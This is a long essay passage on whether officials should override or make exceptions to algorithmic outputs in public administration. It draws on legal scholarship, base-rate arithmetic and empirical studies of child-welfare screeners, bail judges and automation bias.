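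He is right about predictions, at least when the only consequence is that an official opens a file. But the ticket buyer surely has a complaint of her own, because she did the one thing that should have kept her out of trouble. A claimant who reported every euro and still gets a fine could make the same complaint, whatever the effect on deterrence.

The premise is still too strong if "on its own merits" excludes all comparison. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, discusses the related right to be treated as an individual, and doubts that respecting a person requires us to approach them as a completely new case. She also points out that more personal treatment isn't always better. Statistical tools can fit a sentence very closely to an offender's characteristics, which may make it harsher. In her view, such a sentence is wrong because it is based on how other people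 have behaved and not on how this person has.

An agency that never compared cases also could not tell whether it was treating people equally. A weaker premise avoids this problem, namely that before a rule seriously harms someone, somebody should consider whether that person differs in a relevant way from the people the lawmakers wrote it for. This premise still requires a closer look at the man in hospital and the woman with the groceries, and it allows the official to compare them with others.

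More data may not enable a model to catch the exceptions, because the necessary data may never exist. Binns (2018) makes this point in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues had asked people about hypothetical automated decisions. One participant objected to a loan refusal based on other borrowers' behaviour: "He isn't the same person." More data or more subgroups might allow a model to imitate a human reviewer who would have treated this man differently, but a lender cannot know how people with low credit scores would have repaid loans they never received. Similarly, an agency that has always rejected late applications has no files from which a model could learn when to excuse one.

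Adding facts about each person also leaves the model fewer similar people to learn from, as Cen and Raghavan explain. With ten yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 possible sets of answers, so an agency with 100,000 old files has about 98 files per set on average. With twenty questions, there are more than a million possible sets, and the agency has no file for most of them. Real answers are not spread this evenly, and models can learn from people who are similar without being identical. But this helps least when the person is unusual.

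Another argument for the premise is now dated. Cen and Raghavan wrote in 2022 that most data-driven rules have fixed inputs, whereas a judge who hears that a defendant has dependants can take this into account. Language models can now read a letter about a dying sister and pick out a fact that no form asks for, so software is no longer always limited to the answers on a form.

Once the fact is found, someone still has to decide whether it justifies departing from the rule, and old files offer no guidance if officials never dared to make exceptions. Even Huq, who rejects most arguments for human decisions, considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or other normative element. But he was writing in 2020 about predictive models. A language model can produce a plausible case for either leniency or strictness, so ability may no longer be the best reason to keep people involved.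 A better reason is that when an agency sets aside a rule made by parliament, someone with the authority to do so should have to answer for it, which software cannot do.

Even good human judgement often relies on generalisations, as Huq notes, citing the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). The official who accepts the application from the man in hospital believes that a stroke usually leaves people unable to deal with paperwork, that hospitals seldom issue false letters, and that someone who applies nine days after going home probably did not forget. Without such beliefs, the official would have no reason to think that the stroke explained the delay. If individual justice requires judgement without any generalisation, officials cannot provide it either.

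The best answer is to concede that people also generalise when they judge. But a good official can choose which generalisations to use after hearing from the person. The official may at first assume that late applicants are careless, then drop that assumption on learning about the stroke. If the man turns out to have been home for three months, the official can reconsider again. Before the man fell ill, the model's designers had already chosen what it would take into account.

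This answer holds only for officials who ask questions and listen to the replies. An official who has two minutes to look at the same data as the model is also only generalising from them, and probably less well than the software. Putting a person in the process is therefore not enough to satisfy the third premise.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a "right to be an exception to a data-driven rule". It would bind both people and machines, which avoids the question of whether people judge better. Under this right, a decision-maker may not assume that a rule suits a particular person because it works well on average. Before making a harmful decision, the decision-maker must take enough care to rule out that the rule fails for this person. A quick look may be enough when the possible harm is small, but when it is great, the decision-maker should start by assuming that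 the person is an exception.

How much care is enough depends on the harm, on how much relevant information the rule uses about the person (which Cen and Raghavan call individualisation), and on how uncertain the result remains. More information can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but some events are uncertain whatever anyone knows. They give the extreme example of a system that predicts at birth whether a child will ever commit murder. Even if the system used everything there is to know about the newborn, too much would depend on later events to justify locking the child up for life.

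A decision can violate this right even when it is correct. A judge who decided sentences by tossing a coin would get some of them right, but the method would still be unacceptable. A careful decision may also turn out to be wrong without violating the right. The idea is therefore useful to an official, who has to act before anyone knows whether the output is right. On this view, HMRC should not have stopped Maria's Child Benefit merely because it had no record of her return, even if she had in fact emigrated.

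Cen and Raghavan also sketch how people could enforce the right through a procedure modelled on American employment discrimination law. The person would first show that the decision-maker had not properly considered harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The decision-maker could reply that a different decision would have taken significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. The person could then win by pointing to a better procedure without those drawbacks. A claimant in Maria's position could point to the check of payroll records that HMRC used in its pilot, although HMRC might answer that it did not yet have the experienced staff to do it.

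Their "exception" is a person whom a statistical rule fits badly, which is not quite the same as an exception to a correctly applied rule. Most of their argument concerns the risk of relying on an output that may be wrong. The groceries case carries no such risk, because the agency knows who brought the food, how often, and what it was worth. A decision to reclaim the €2,080 could use every relevant fact and leave no uncertainty, so it would probably pass their test.

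An official can use Cen and Raghavan's framework to decide how carefully to check an output before acting on it. To justify an exception, the official needs a further argument that the rule, though it correctly applies, should not have this result for this person. One of Cen and Raghavan's own examples contains such an argument. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the offender's character and the circumstances of the offence, even when nobody doubts that the defendant committed the murder.

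### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. In the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account, the mistake came to light only because "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Huq disagrees that the case shows why people need a right to a human decision, although it seems to.

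Huq argues that an error does not by itself prove that the state has wronged someone. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means society accepts some wrongful convictions. The important question is whether the system that judged Taylor was flawed. Even if it was, a human might have made more mistakes, since the evidence he cites suggests that machines often make fewer on tasks both can perform. An agency that reviews individual decisions also has less time to test the system that produces them.

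Huq also does not accept that a human decision is necessarily more dignified. A welfare claimant may have to explain her failings to a stranger who is in a hurry or simply dislikes her, and she may prefer a machine that doesn't judge her. Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He means at least that the system does not rely on flawed training data and meets the usual industry standards, which is broader than the statistical calibration of scores.

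Much of this is persuasive for error corrections, because one repair to HMRC's matching would help everyone who comes home through Dublin. But until HMRC makes that repair, a mother like Maria still has to pay her bills. Huq also compares decisions by people with decisions by machines, but an official who can override the machine sees its output and changes it only in some cases. That combination could be better or worse than either alone, depending on which outputs the official changes.

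Huq distinguishes between a person who wants to correct the facts and one who seeks an exception from the rule, and he doubts that either interest justifies a general right to a human decision. He may be right, since most people do not need an exception, and many of those who do could get one without a right to have a person decide the case from the start. But a well-calibrated machine decision would not help the woman with the groceries, because the calculation in her case is already correct. She needs someone with the authority to set the result aside, and this should be a person if, as Huq believes, machines are unsuited to normative decisions.

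He also warns that individuals may be too erratic a safeguard, because a right that people must invoke themselves depends on who invokes it. This is also a problem for maatwerk.

### The equality objection

When an official makes an exception for one person, someone else in the same position may not get one. After the childcare benefits affair, when many Dutch politicians were calling for more maatwerk, Paul de Beer, a professor of labour relations at the University of Amsterdam, argued against it in *Maatwerk is geen oplossing* ("Maatwerk is not a solution", 2021). He relies on *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about how much professional judgements vary. In many of the experiments they report, experts who received identical information about a case reached very different conclusions. The same expert may also decide differently on another day, for example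 because the weather is better or a favourite football team has won.

Such variation differs from bias, which pushes judgements in one direction. De Beer imagines two applicants in identical circumstances, one of whom gets nothing while the other gets twice the proper amount. Both decisions are wrong, even though the average is correct. The injustice is also hard to detect, because each official can give a convincing reason for the decision. And since no two cases are alike, a citizen can hardly prove that someone else was treated better.

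De Beer applies this to the childcare benefits affair. With more discretion, some officials would have overlooked a small mistake or agreed to an easier repayment plan, while others would have applied the law strictly. There might never have been a scandal, but he doubts that the system would have been much fairer. Parliament's investigators called what happened an "unprecedented injustice", and he thinks that with maatwerk the injustice might have gone unnoticed.

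His argument is not a convincing reason to refuse all exceptions. Suppose officials spared 90 of the 300 people for whom a rule has an unacceptable result. The other 210 could rightly complain of unequal treatment, but treating the 90 just as badly would not help them. The invisibility is a more serious problem. If the 90 are the people who argue best, they may also be the ones who would otherwise have gone to court or to a newspaper. By sparing them, the agency could keep a bad rule in force for everyone else.

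Exceptions are likely to favour such people. The woman who is nursing her sister will get one only if she realises that it matters why her sister moved in, and manages to tell an official. De Beer points to Dutch primary schools, which may depart from a pupil's final test result when they recommend a type of secondary school. These departures often disadvantage pupils of lower socio-economic status. Binns likewise warns that if human judgement enters algorithmic decisions unevenly, individual justice may become unequal. Unlike random variation, this kind of inequality repeatedly harms the same groups.

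Until 1974, Dutch municipalities could decide for themselves how much welfare to pay, and the amounts differed considerably from place to place. In 1980 the government also set national criteria for who should receive welfare. De Beer regards these national rules as progress and fears that more maatwerk would reverse it.

He does not think the obvious remedies would solve the problem. Training reduces the variation but cannot turn every official into a top expert. A team meeting about difficult cases may even increase the variation, because the first person to speak influences the rest. Several officials could judge a case independently, but this is expensive, and the applicant may have to tell the same story several times.

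De Beer therefore prefers to improve the general rules. In his view, the result of the rule or algorithm should be the default, and officials should depart from it, with reasons, only where it conflicts with reasonableness or decency. The agency should then monitor these departures. If one official is much milder than the model, or is stricter only with young applicants or those with a foreign background, colleagues should discuss it. If many officials depart from the output in the same direction, the agency should examine the rule or algorithm. He thinks this would probably have revealed sooner in the childcare case that officials found the rules too harsh, though politicians might still have done nothing about it. Despite the title of his article, he accepts some exceptions and objects only to maatwerk as the normal way to decide cases.

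His proposal also suggests that an agency can answer the equality objection by treating like exceptions alike. An official who writes "the applicant was in hospital until the deadline and applied within two weeks of going home" gives colleagues a reason they can apply to the next patient, provided the agency keeps such reasons where they can find them. "The applicant made a sincere impression" gives them very little to apply. If the same reason keeps coming up, the agency or the legislator can make it part of the rule. Groceries from parents are a good candidate because they are fairly common. Once there is a rule that food gifts below a certain value do not count, an output that still deducts them is an error, and software can apply the rule to everyone, including people who would never have thought to ask for an exception.

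An agency cannot keep turning every exception into a new condition, because it would end up with the kind of complicated scheme that made people call for maatwerk. De Beer notes that detailed rules themselves cause mistakes, both by the people who fill in the forms and by the officials who assess them. Some exceptions are better left to an official because they will hardly ever recur.

Treating like exceptions alike also does little for people who stay silent, unless the agency looks for them. After making an exception for one woman's groceries, it can use a computer to search its files for other people from whom it reclaimed money for food, and reopen their cases. A computer could not find other people who had taken in a dying relative, because the form had no question about why the second adult moved in. The agency would have to write and ask everyone whose benefit it had reduced for sharing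 a home.

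## When an override makes the decision better

People can disagree about whether an exception was justified, but an agency can, at least in principle, count how many errors officials correct and how many they cause. When the model is almost always right, officials have to be remarkably good at recognising wrong outputs to correct more errors than they cause.

### Reversal and the second look

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. An official reads all the files and doubts 70 of the wrong outputs and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 right ones. If she reverses every output she doubts, she corrects 70 errors and makes 495 new ones. With the 30 errors she missed, that leaves 525 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if she had reversed none.

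She recognises 70% of the wrong outputs and accepts 95% of the right ones, so she is not careless. Her difficulty is the base rate, which also caused the false flags in the benefit example. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so she wrongly doubts many outputs even if she doubts only a small share of the right ones. To break even, she could doubt no more than 70 of the 9,900 right outputs, or about 1 in 141.

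The same official would be useful with a worse model:

| Wrong outputs among 10,000 | Wrong outputs she doubts | Right outputs she doubts | Errors if she reverses all of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,400 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 450 | 750 |
| 100 | 70 | 495 | 525 |
| 10 | 7 | 500 | 503 |

The official's reversals reduce errors as long as the model gets more than about 1 output in 15 wrong. An agency that replaces a mediocre model with an excellent one should therefore expect its officials' overrides to do more harm than before, even if the officials work just as well.

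She could instead take a second look at each doubtful case before anyone decides whether to follow or override the output, for example by phoning the applicant, asking for a payslip or searching another register. If she then reaches the right answer in 95% of the 565 doubtful cases, she gets about 28 of them wrong. Adding the 30 errors she never doubted brings the total to about 58.

The figure of 95% assumes that she learns something new. If she only looks at the same screen for longer, she will probably end up with the same doubt. The assumption is also less generous than it seems, because an official who confirmed the model in all 565 cases would be right in 495 of them, or 88%. A second look that is right less often than that makes decisions worse. To find out whether second looks work, an agency should count separately how many wrong outputs its officials correct and how many right ones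 they leave unchanged.

If each second look takes half an hour, 565 of them take about 280 hours and prevent 42 errors, or nearly seven hours per error. That is a lot of time to spend preventing an error in a parking fine, but very little when the error would affect a family's income.

### The decision rule

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. To drop that assumption, let *p* be the chance that a doubted output is wrong, *B* the benefit of correcting a wrong output, and *C* the cost of mistakenly overriding a right one. An override gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. If the only choice is between following and reversing the output, the official should override when

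*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

or, put differently, when *B*/*C* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. In the example, *p* is 70 out of 565, or about 12%, and (1 − *p*)/*p* is 495/70, or about 7. Outright reversal therefore pays only if a correction is worth about seven times what a mistaken override costs. If the two are worth the same, *p* has to be over 50%.

The 12% is an average over strong and weak doubts. An official who has seen the misread payslip is practically certain the output is wrong and can correct it at once. If she only finds an applicant's story odd, *p* may be far below 12%. Her confidence is a poor guide, because she could feel fairly sure every time and still be right in only one case out of eight. To find out how often her doubts are right, she has to record them and their outcomes.

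### Stopping a benefit and granting one

Suppose the model recommends stopping a benefit of €300 a month, and the official sees a 12% chance that the recommendation is wrong. If the official overrides it, the agency pays for another month. If the model was wrong, the override spares an entitled family, say, €2,400 of harm from lost income, rent arrears and collection costs. If the model was right, the public loses €300. A correction is therefore worth eight times what a mistaken override costs. The override's expected benefit is €288 (12% of €2,400) and its expected cost is €264 (88% of €300), so it is narrowly worthwhile.

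If the model instead recommends granting the same benefit and the official doubts that, an override would be a refusal. Correcting a wrong output now saves €300, while a mistaken refusal does €2,400 of harm. She should therefore refuse only if she is at least 89% sure that the applicant is not entitled. The same 12% doubt that justifies overriding a recommendation to stop the benefit is far too little to justify overriding a recommendation to grant it. The result would be different for a large subsidy to a company that may no longer exist when the agency tries to recover the money.

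In both cases, a second look is better than either following or reversing the model's output. When the model recommends stopping the benefit, following the output has an expected loss of €297 and reversing it has an expected loss of €263. A second look that is right 95% of the time reduces the expected loss to €28, so it is worth up to €235 of the official's time. The agency should keep paying in the meantime, because continuing a benefit by mistake does less harm than stopping one by mistake. In its second rollout, HMRC gave claimants a month to answer before it suspended any payments.

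These euro amounts are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. But an agency that acts on doubtful outputs implicitly puts a value on both mistakes. In HMRC's pilot, 39% of the enquiries ended without a finding of ineligibility. If all those people were eligible, continuing to pay during the enquiry would have been better as long as a wrongful stop did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. For the first full rollout, the National Audit Office estimated that 38% of the investigated matches concerned ineligible people. On that estimate, whose meaning HMRC disputes, continuing to pay would have been better even if both mistakes were equally harmful.

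### Call screeners in Allegheny County

The example assumes that the official notices 70% of the errors. It is hard to measure how many errors a real official notices, because normally nobody knows which outputs were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a chance to find out.

When someone phones the county's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send the report on for investigation. Since August 2016, a model has helped by turning hundreds of pieces of administrative data about the family into a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that the authorities will later place a child outside the home or that someone will report the child again. If the placement score is 18 or higher, the screener sees the label "mandatory screen-in" but can still close the report with a supervisor's approval.

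For some time the system calculated certain inputs wrongly, mainly because database queries returned zeros, so some screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. They used 11,802 reports from before and after the model was introduced, excluding those on which screeners had no choice.

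The screeners did pay attention to the model. They sent on about 45% of all reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, they sent on 58% before and 71% after. But they did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they sent on almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the reports they received from this range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the others. A report that deserved the mandatory label had about the same chance of investigation whatever score was displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

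The screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They sent on for investigation 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Some of the mislabelled reports may have deserved investigation anyway, since many of the miscalculations were small and a true score of 17 is still high. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners recognised an exaggerated score. This matters for benefits, because a parent whom a model wrongly marks as a fraud risk has a score that is too high, the kind of error the screeners handled less well.

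De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did as well as they did largely because they still had the phone call and the original data system. The fault had damaged the inputs to the score but not the records, so a screener could find a history of earlier reports that the model had counted as zero. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score. It is unknown whether people hired later would notice as much, and a study of past decisions cannot separate the effect of experience from that of access to other information. The study does show that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, is not inevitable.

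A later study of the same county, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), repeated the team's earlier calculations of racial disparities using corrected data from the county. If the county had investigated every child the model rated as high risk, it would have investigated 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children reported to it, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners working with the model sent on 50.2% of the Black children and 43.1% of the white children for investigation, a gap of 7.1 points.

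The model on its own would have widened the gap between Black and white children even with a much stricter threshold, so the widening wouldn't have come only from investigating more children of both groups. The mandatory label, which uses such a threshold, applied to 32.5% of the Black children and 20.8% of the white children, a gap of 11.7 points. Before the county had the model, the gap was 7.8 points. The screeners therefore mostly prevented the model from widening a difference that already existed.

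It is unclear whether the screeners also made fewer mistakes. In the original analysis, the model alone was right for 51.0% of the children and the screeners for 46.5%. With the new data and new rules for which reports to include, the model was right for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. A manager who had discouraged overrides because of the first figures would have relied on a ranking that the second analysis reversed.

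### Bail judges

The evidence least favorable to overrides comes from American bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges were free to ignore the recommendation. They overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

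By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new offence before the case ends. Angelova and colleagues call both outcomes misconduct. Counting misconduct alone would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people, so the researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, and overrides it only out of leniency, performs as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

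They also could not know what jailed defendants would have done if released. In this court, chance largely determined which judge handled a case within a given shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone up to a certain risk score, and their cases show fairly well how that whole group behaves. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if all defendants up to each score had been released.

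They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and the better judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally. The results hardly changed when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or the estimated social cost of each kind of misconduct.

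The judges seem to have acted much like the official who reverses whatever she doubts, partly because of their working conditions. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant or a lawyer. The hearing took less than five minutes, and the judge seldom asked a question. The study therefore shows what happens when people reverse outputs without checking the case further. A judge who had first phoned the defendant's employer might have done better.

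It also concerns one algorithm in one city. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on such tools, most of it American, and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on decisions about bail and sentencing. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence about when this helps. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had not seen it. One of the teams that analysed the trial found that the tool made more mistakes about reoffending than the judges did without it, and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. Overriding a tool like that may well improve the decision. The review is not exhaustive, because its search for studies was selective, but its mixed findings are a good reason not to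 apply the 90% to officials everywhere.

### A trial in which discretion worked

A randomised trial in another American county suggests the opposite. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of about five child-protection workers who meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They have only minutes for each report and can investigate about 30% of them. For a random subset of the trial's 4,681 cases, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The team decided whether to look at the score and how to use it.

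Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the other group, although the teams in both groups investigated about the same number of families. The teams with the score found more of the children who were at risk of harm, and they did so without investigating more of the children with high scores. An analysis of the notes from their meetings suggests that the score saved them the work of piecing together the family's history and directed their attention to things it did not cover, such as how the family's circumstances had changed. The improvement was greatest in complicated cases, including those in which the workers had written that they were unsure.

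Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the hospital figures, because the law and practical objections ruled out having the algorithm alone decide for one group of families. They estimate smaller differences between ethnic and income groups too, but these results are not statistically significant by the usual standards, and only 4% of the children were Black.

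One of their explanations is that the score predicted how much danger a child was in, while the workers also seem to have considered whether an investigation would make a difference. For example, a child may be at high risk in a family that an investigator visited last week, and another visit would add nothing new. A team that closes this report overrides the score without disputing its prediction.

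### What good overriders know

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between two things a judge can add to a prediction. These are relevant facts missing from the model's data, and noise, meaning impressions that stand out but do little to predict the outcome, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. An override tends to improve a decision when it is based on missing facts and to worsen it when it is based on noise. The official may find it hard to tell the two apart, because both feel like knowing something about the case.

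Angelova and colleagues tested this on their judges. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm equally often, at similar risk scores, and used the data available to the algorithm in much the same way. The researchers then trained a new model to predict each group's release decisions from those data alone. The better judges made better decisions than the model predicted for them, so whatever else they took into account must have helped. The worse judges made worse decisions than predicted, and would have done better if they had used the data in their usual way and ignored everything else in the report.

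The details of those reports show that the worse judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They paid too little attention to warnings that did predict it, such as a violent charge or an official's note that the defendant was a threat to others. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, whereas the better judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money. After news that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the worse judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not noticeably change.

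HMRC's payroll check drew on useful knowledge because it added wage information that the travel records lack. When an official doubts an output, it is therefore most useful for her to ask which relevant fact the model's data left out. If she can name one, such as the hospital admission of the man who applied late, she has a reason to look again and perhaps to override the model. If she can name only facts the model has already taken into account, an override would improve the decision only if she weighs them better than the model does, and the bail study suggests that officials usually don't.

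An agency would find it hard to give the power to override only to people who use it well. Experience, a law degree, gender and political affiliation did not predict which bail judges were good at it. Police work was the only background that did, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Past performance was a better guide, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But even with about 600 cases per judge on average, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how good any one judge was. An official who overrides twenty outputs a year would not produce enough cases in a whole career for her manager to tell.

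Public pressure does not seem to help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges who faced re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges went back to their earlier behaviour afterwards. They were presumably thinking of how a mistake could harm them, which the decision rule does not take into account. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

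### Why the studies cannot score exceptions

All these studies compare decisions with a measurable outcome, such as a missed court date or a hospital admission. This works for error correction, and it worked especially well for bail because the law gave the judges a single aim. Angelova and colleagues point out that it is much harder to say whether discretion improved a sentencing decision, because a judge may pursue several aims at once. A judge who gives a shorter sentence than the risk score suggests may have misjudged the risk, or may have thought that the offence did not deserve more.

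Most public services are more like sentencing than like bail. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months observing a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), they note that the intended outcomes of public services are often poorly and inconsistently defined, and that a person's situation can improve and collapse several times, so it is hard to say when a decision has succeeded. Stapleton and colleagues raise a related objection to measuring Allegheny County's screeners against the model's own targets. The screeners did not agree that these were the right things to predict, and were not trying to predict them.

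The problem is worse for exceptions, because the output is correct by the only standard the test uses. If an official lets the woman whose mother bought her groceries keep the €2,080, that decision counts as an error in any comparison with the rule, however good the reasons. The decision rule does not help either, because *p* is zero. The official accepts that the output follows the rule but questions whether the rule should have this result, and no later event will show who was right.

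Making exceptions can greatly increase an agency's error count. If 300 in 100,000 correct outputs have an unacceptable result, as in the earlier example, the official with the second looks has 30 such cases among her 10,000. She has reduced the number of errors from 100 to 58. If she also makes all 30 exceptions, an auditor who checks her decisions against the rule will count 88 errors and may conclude that most of her work was wasted. If her manager judges her by that number, she will soon learn to apply the rule even when the result is unacceptable, as in reclaiming the grocery money.

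## Why officials seldom depart from the output

An official may see that a result is unacceptable but let it stand because she knows her manager will count an exception as an error. Another may let a wrong output stand because he noticed nothing odd, or because he noticed something but assumed the software was right. The agency's records look the same in each case, since someone confirmed the output. These cases need different remedies, because more time will not help an official who fears blame, nor will protection from blame help one who saw nothing wrong.

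### Rare errors are easy to miss

Suppose an official handles 20 cases a day with a model that is right in 99% of them. On average she sees one wrong output per five-day week, and if the errors fall at random, more than a third of her weeks have none. If developers raise the accuracy to 99.9%, she sees an average of one every ten weeks and has to stay alert for errors she hardly ever finds.

Psychologists have studied this problem mostly by asking people to look at a long series of images, such as X-rays of luggage, and say whether each contains a target, such as a knife. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the share of targets missed was four times as high when only 1% of the images contained one as when half did. This is called the low-prevalence effect, or rarity effect.

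Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell images with a target from images without one hardly changed. But their criterion, the amount of evidence they want before they report a target, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift that made them more likely to answer that there was no target. Radiologists and airport security officers showed no reliable difference from untrained participants. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and decide sooner that there is nothing to find.

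The official in the earlier example doubted 70% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. Suppose that after months of nearly faultless outputs she wants more evidence before she doubts anything, and now doubts only 1% of the right ones. If she is as good as before at telling right from wrong outputs, she will notice about 44% of the wrong ones, according to the standard equations for such judgements. Among 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, she now misses 56 errors instead of 30, but 31% of her doubts are justified instead of 12%. Her reluctance to doubt is partly sensible, especially if she would otherwise reverse everything she doubts. It does the most harm where a missed error deprives a family of its income and a needless doubt leads only to a phone call.

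The laboratory results may exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can mean that researchers did not publish weaker results, and they lacked usable data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* also found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

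The criterion also shifted further when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because people learn from a long run of correct "nothing there" answers how rare the targets are. Caruso and colleagues report that the shift disappeared in some tasks without feedback. It reversed in experiments where people sorted single items into categories, and they began to put doubtful items in the category that had become rare.

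It is uncertain how far this applies to officials who read files. Looking through scan-car photographs for a disabled parking card is a visual search, but judging whether an applicant's story is believable is closer to sorting items into categories. The official making that judgement also seldom hears how her cases ended, so rarity alone may affect her judgement less than the baggage experiments suggest. But she does get feedback when she checks a case further. If 12% of her doubts are justified and she phones 20 applicants she has doubts about, she will find that the model was right in about 18 cases, and she may well conclude that phoning is a waste of time.

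The effect can also get into the model through its training data. Holmes, Martin and Trueblood (2026), who combined earlier experiments with a field experiment, warn that people who label cases to train AI also miss rare events such as fraud. Developers then train the model on these flawed labels. An official who checks its output may be looking for the kind of error that people like her overlooked when they labelled the data.

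### Automation bias and selective adherence

An official may miss an error because errors are rare. But automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output too little, can occur even when errors are common. People may disregard evidence that contradicts the output or never look for it. Researchers documented this bias in aviation and health care long before public agencies used learning models.

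In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether people defer to algorithmic predictions, using three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they read a personnel officer's short assessment and saw a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told participants that the score was 95% accurate. They told a randomly chosen group that an algorithm had produced it, and the rest that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants could not follow both.

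In the first experiment, with 605 citizens in February 2020, 11.5% of those who saw an algorithm's score dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 11.9% of those who saw the consultants' score. In the second, with 904 citizens a month later, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. About four in five participants relied on the written assessment instead. Citizens were relevant participants because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards.

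The second experiment also tested selective adherence, which means following an output mainly when it fits what a person already believes about a group. Some participants saw the teacher with the lowest score under the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, while the others saw her under a typically Dutch surname. The third experiment repeated this with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021. The table shows the share of participants of Dutch descent who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

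| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, 2020 | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, 2020 | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, 2021 | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, 2021 | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

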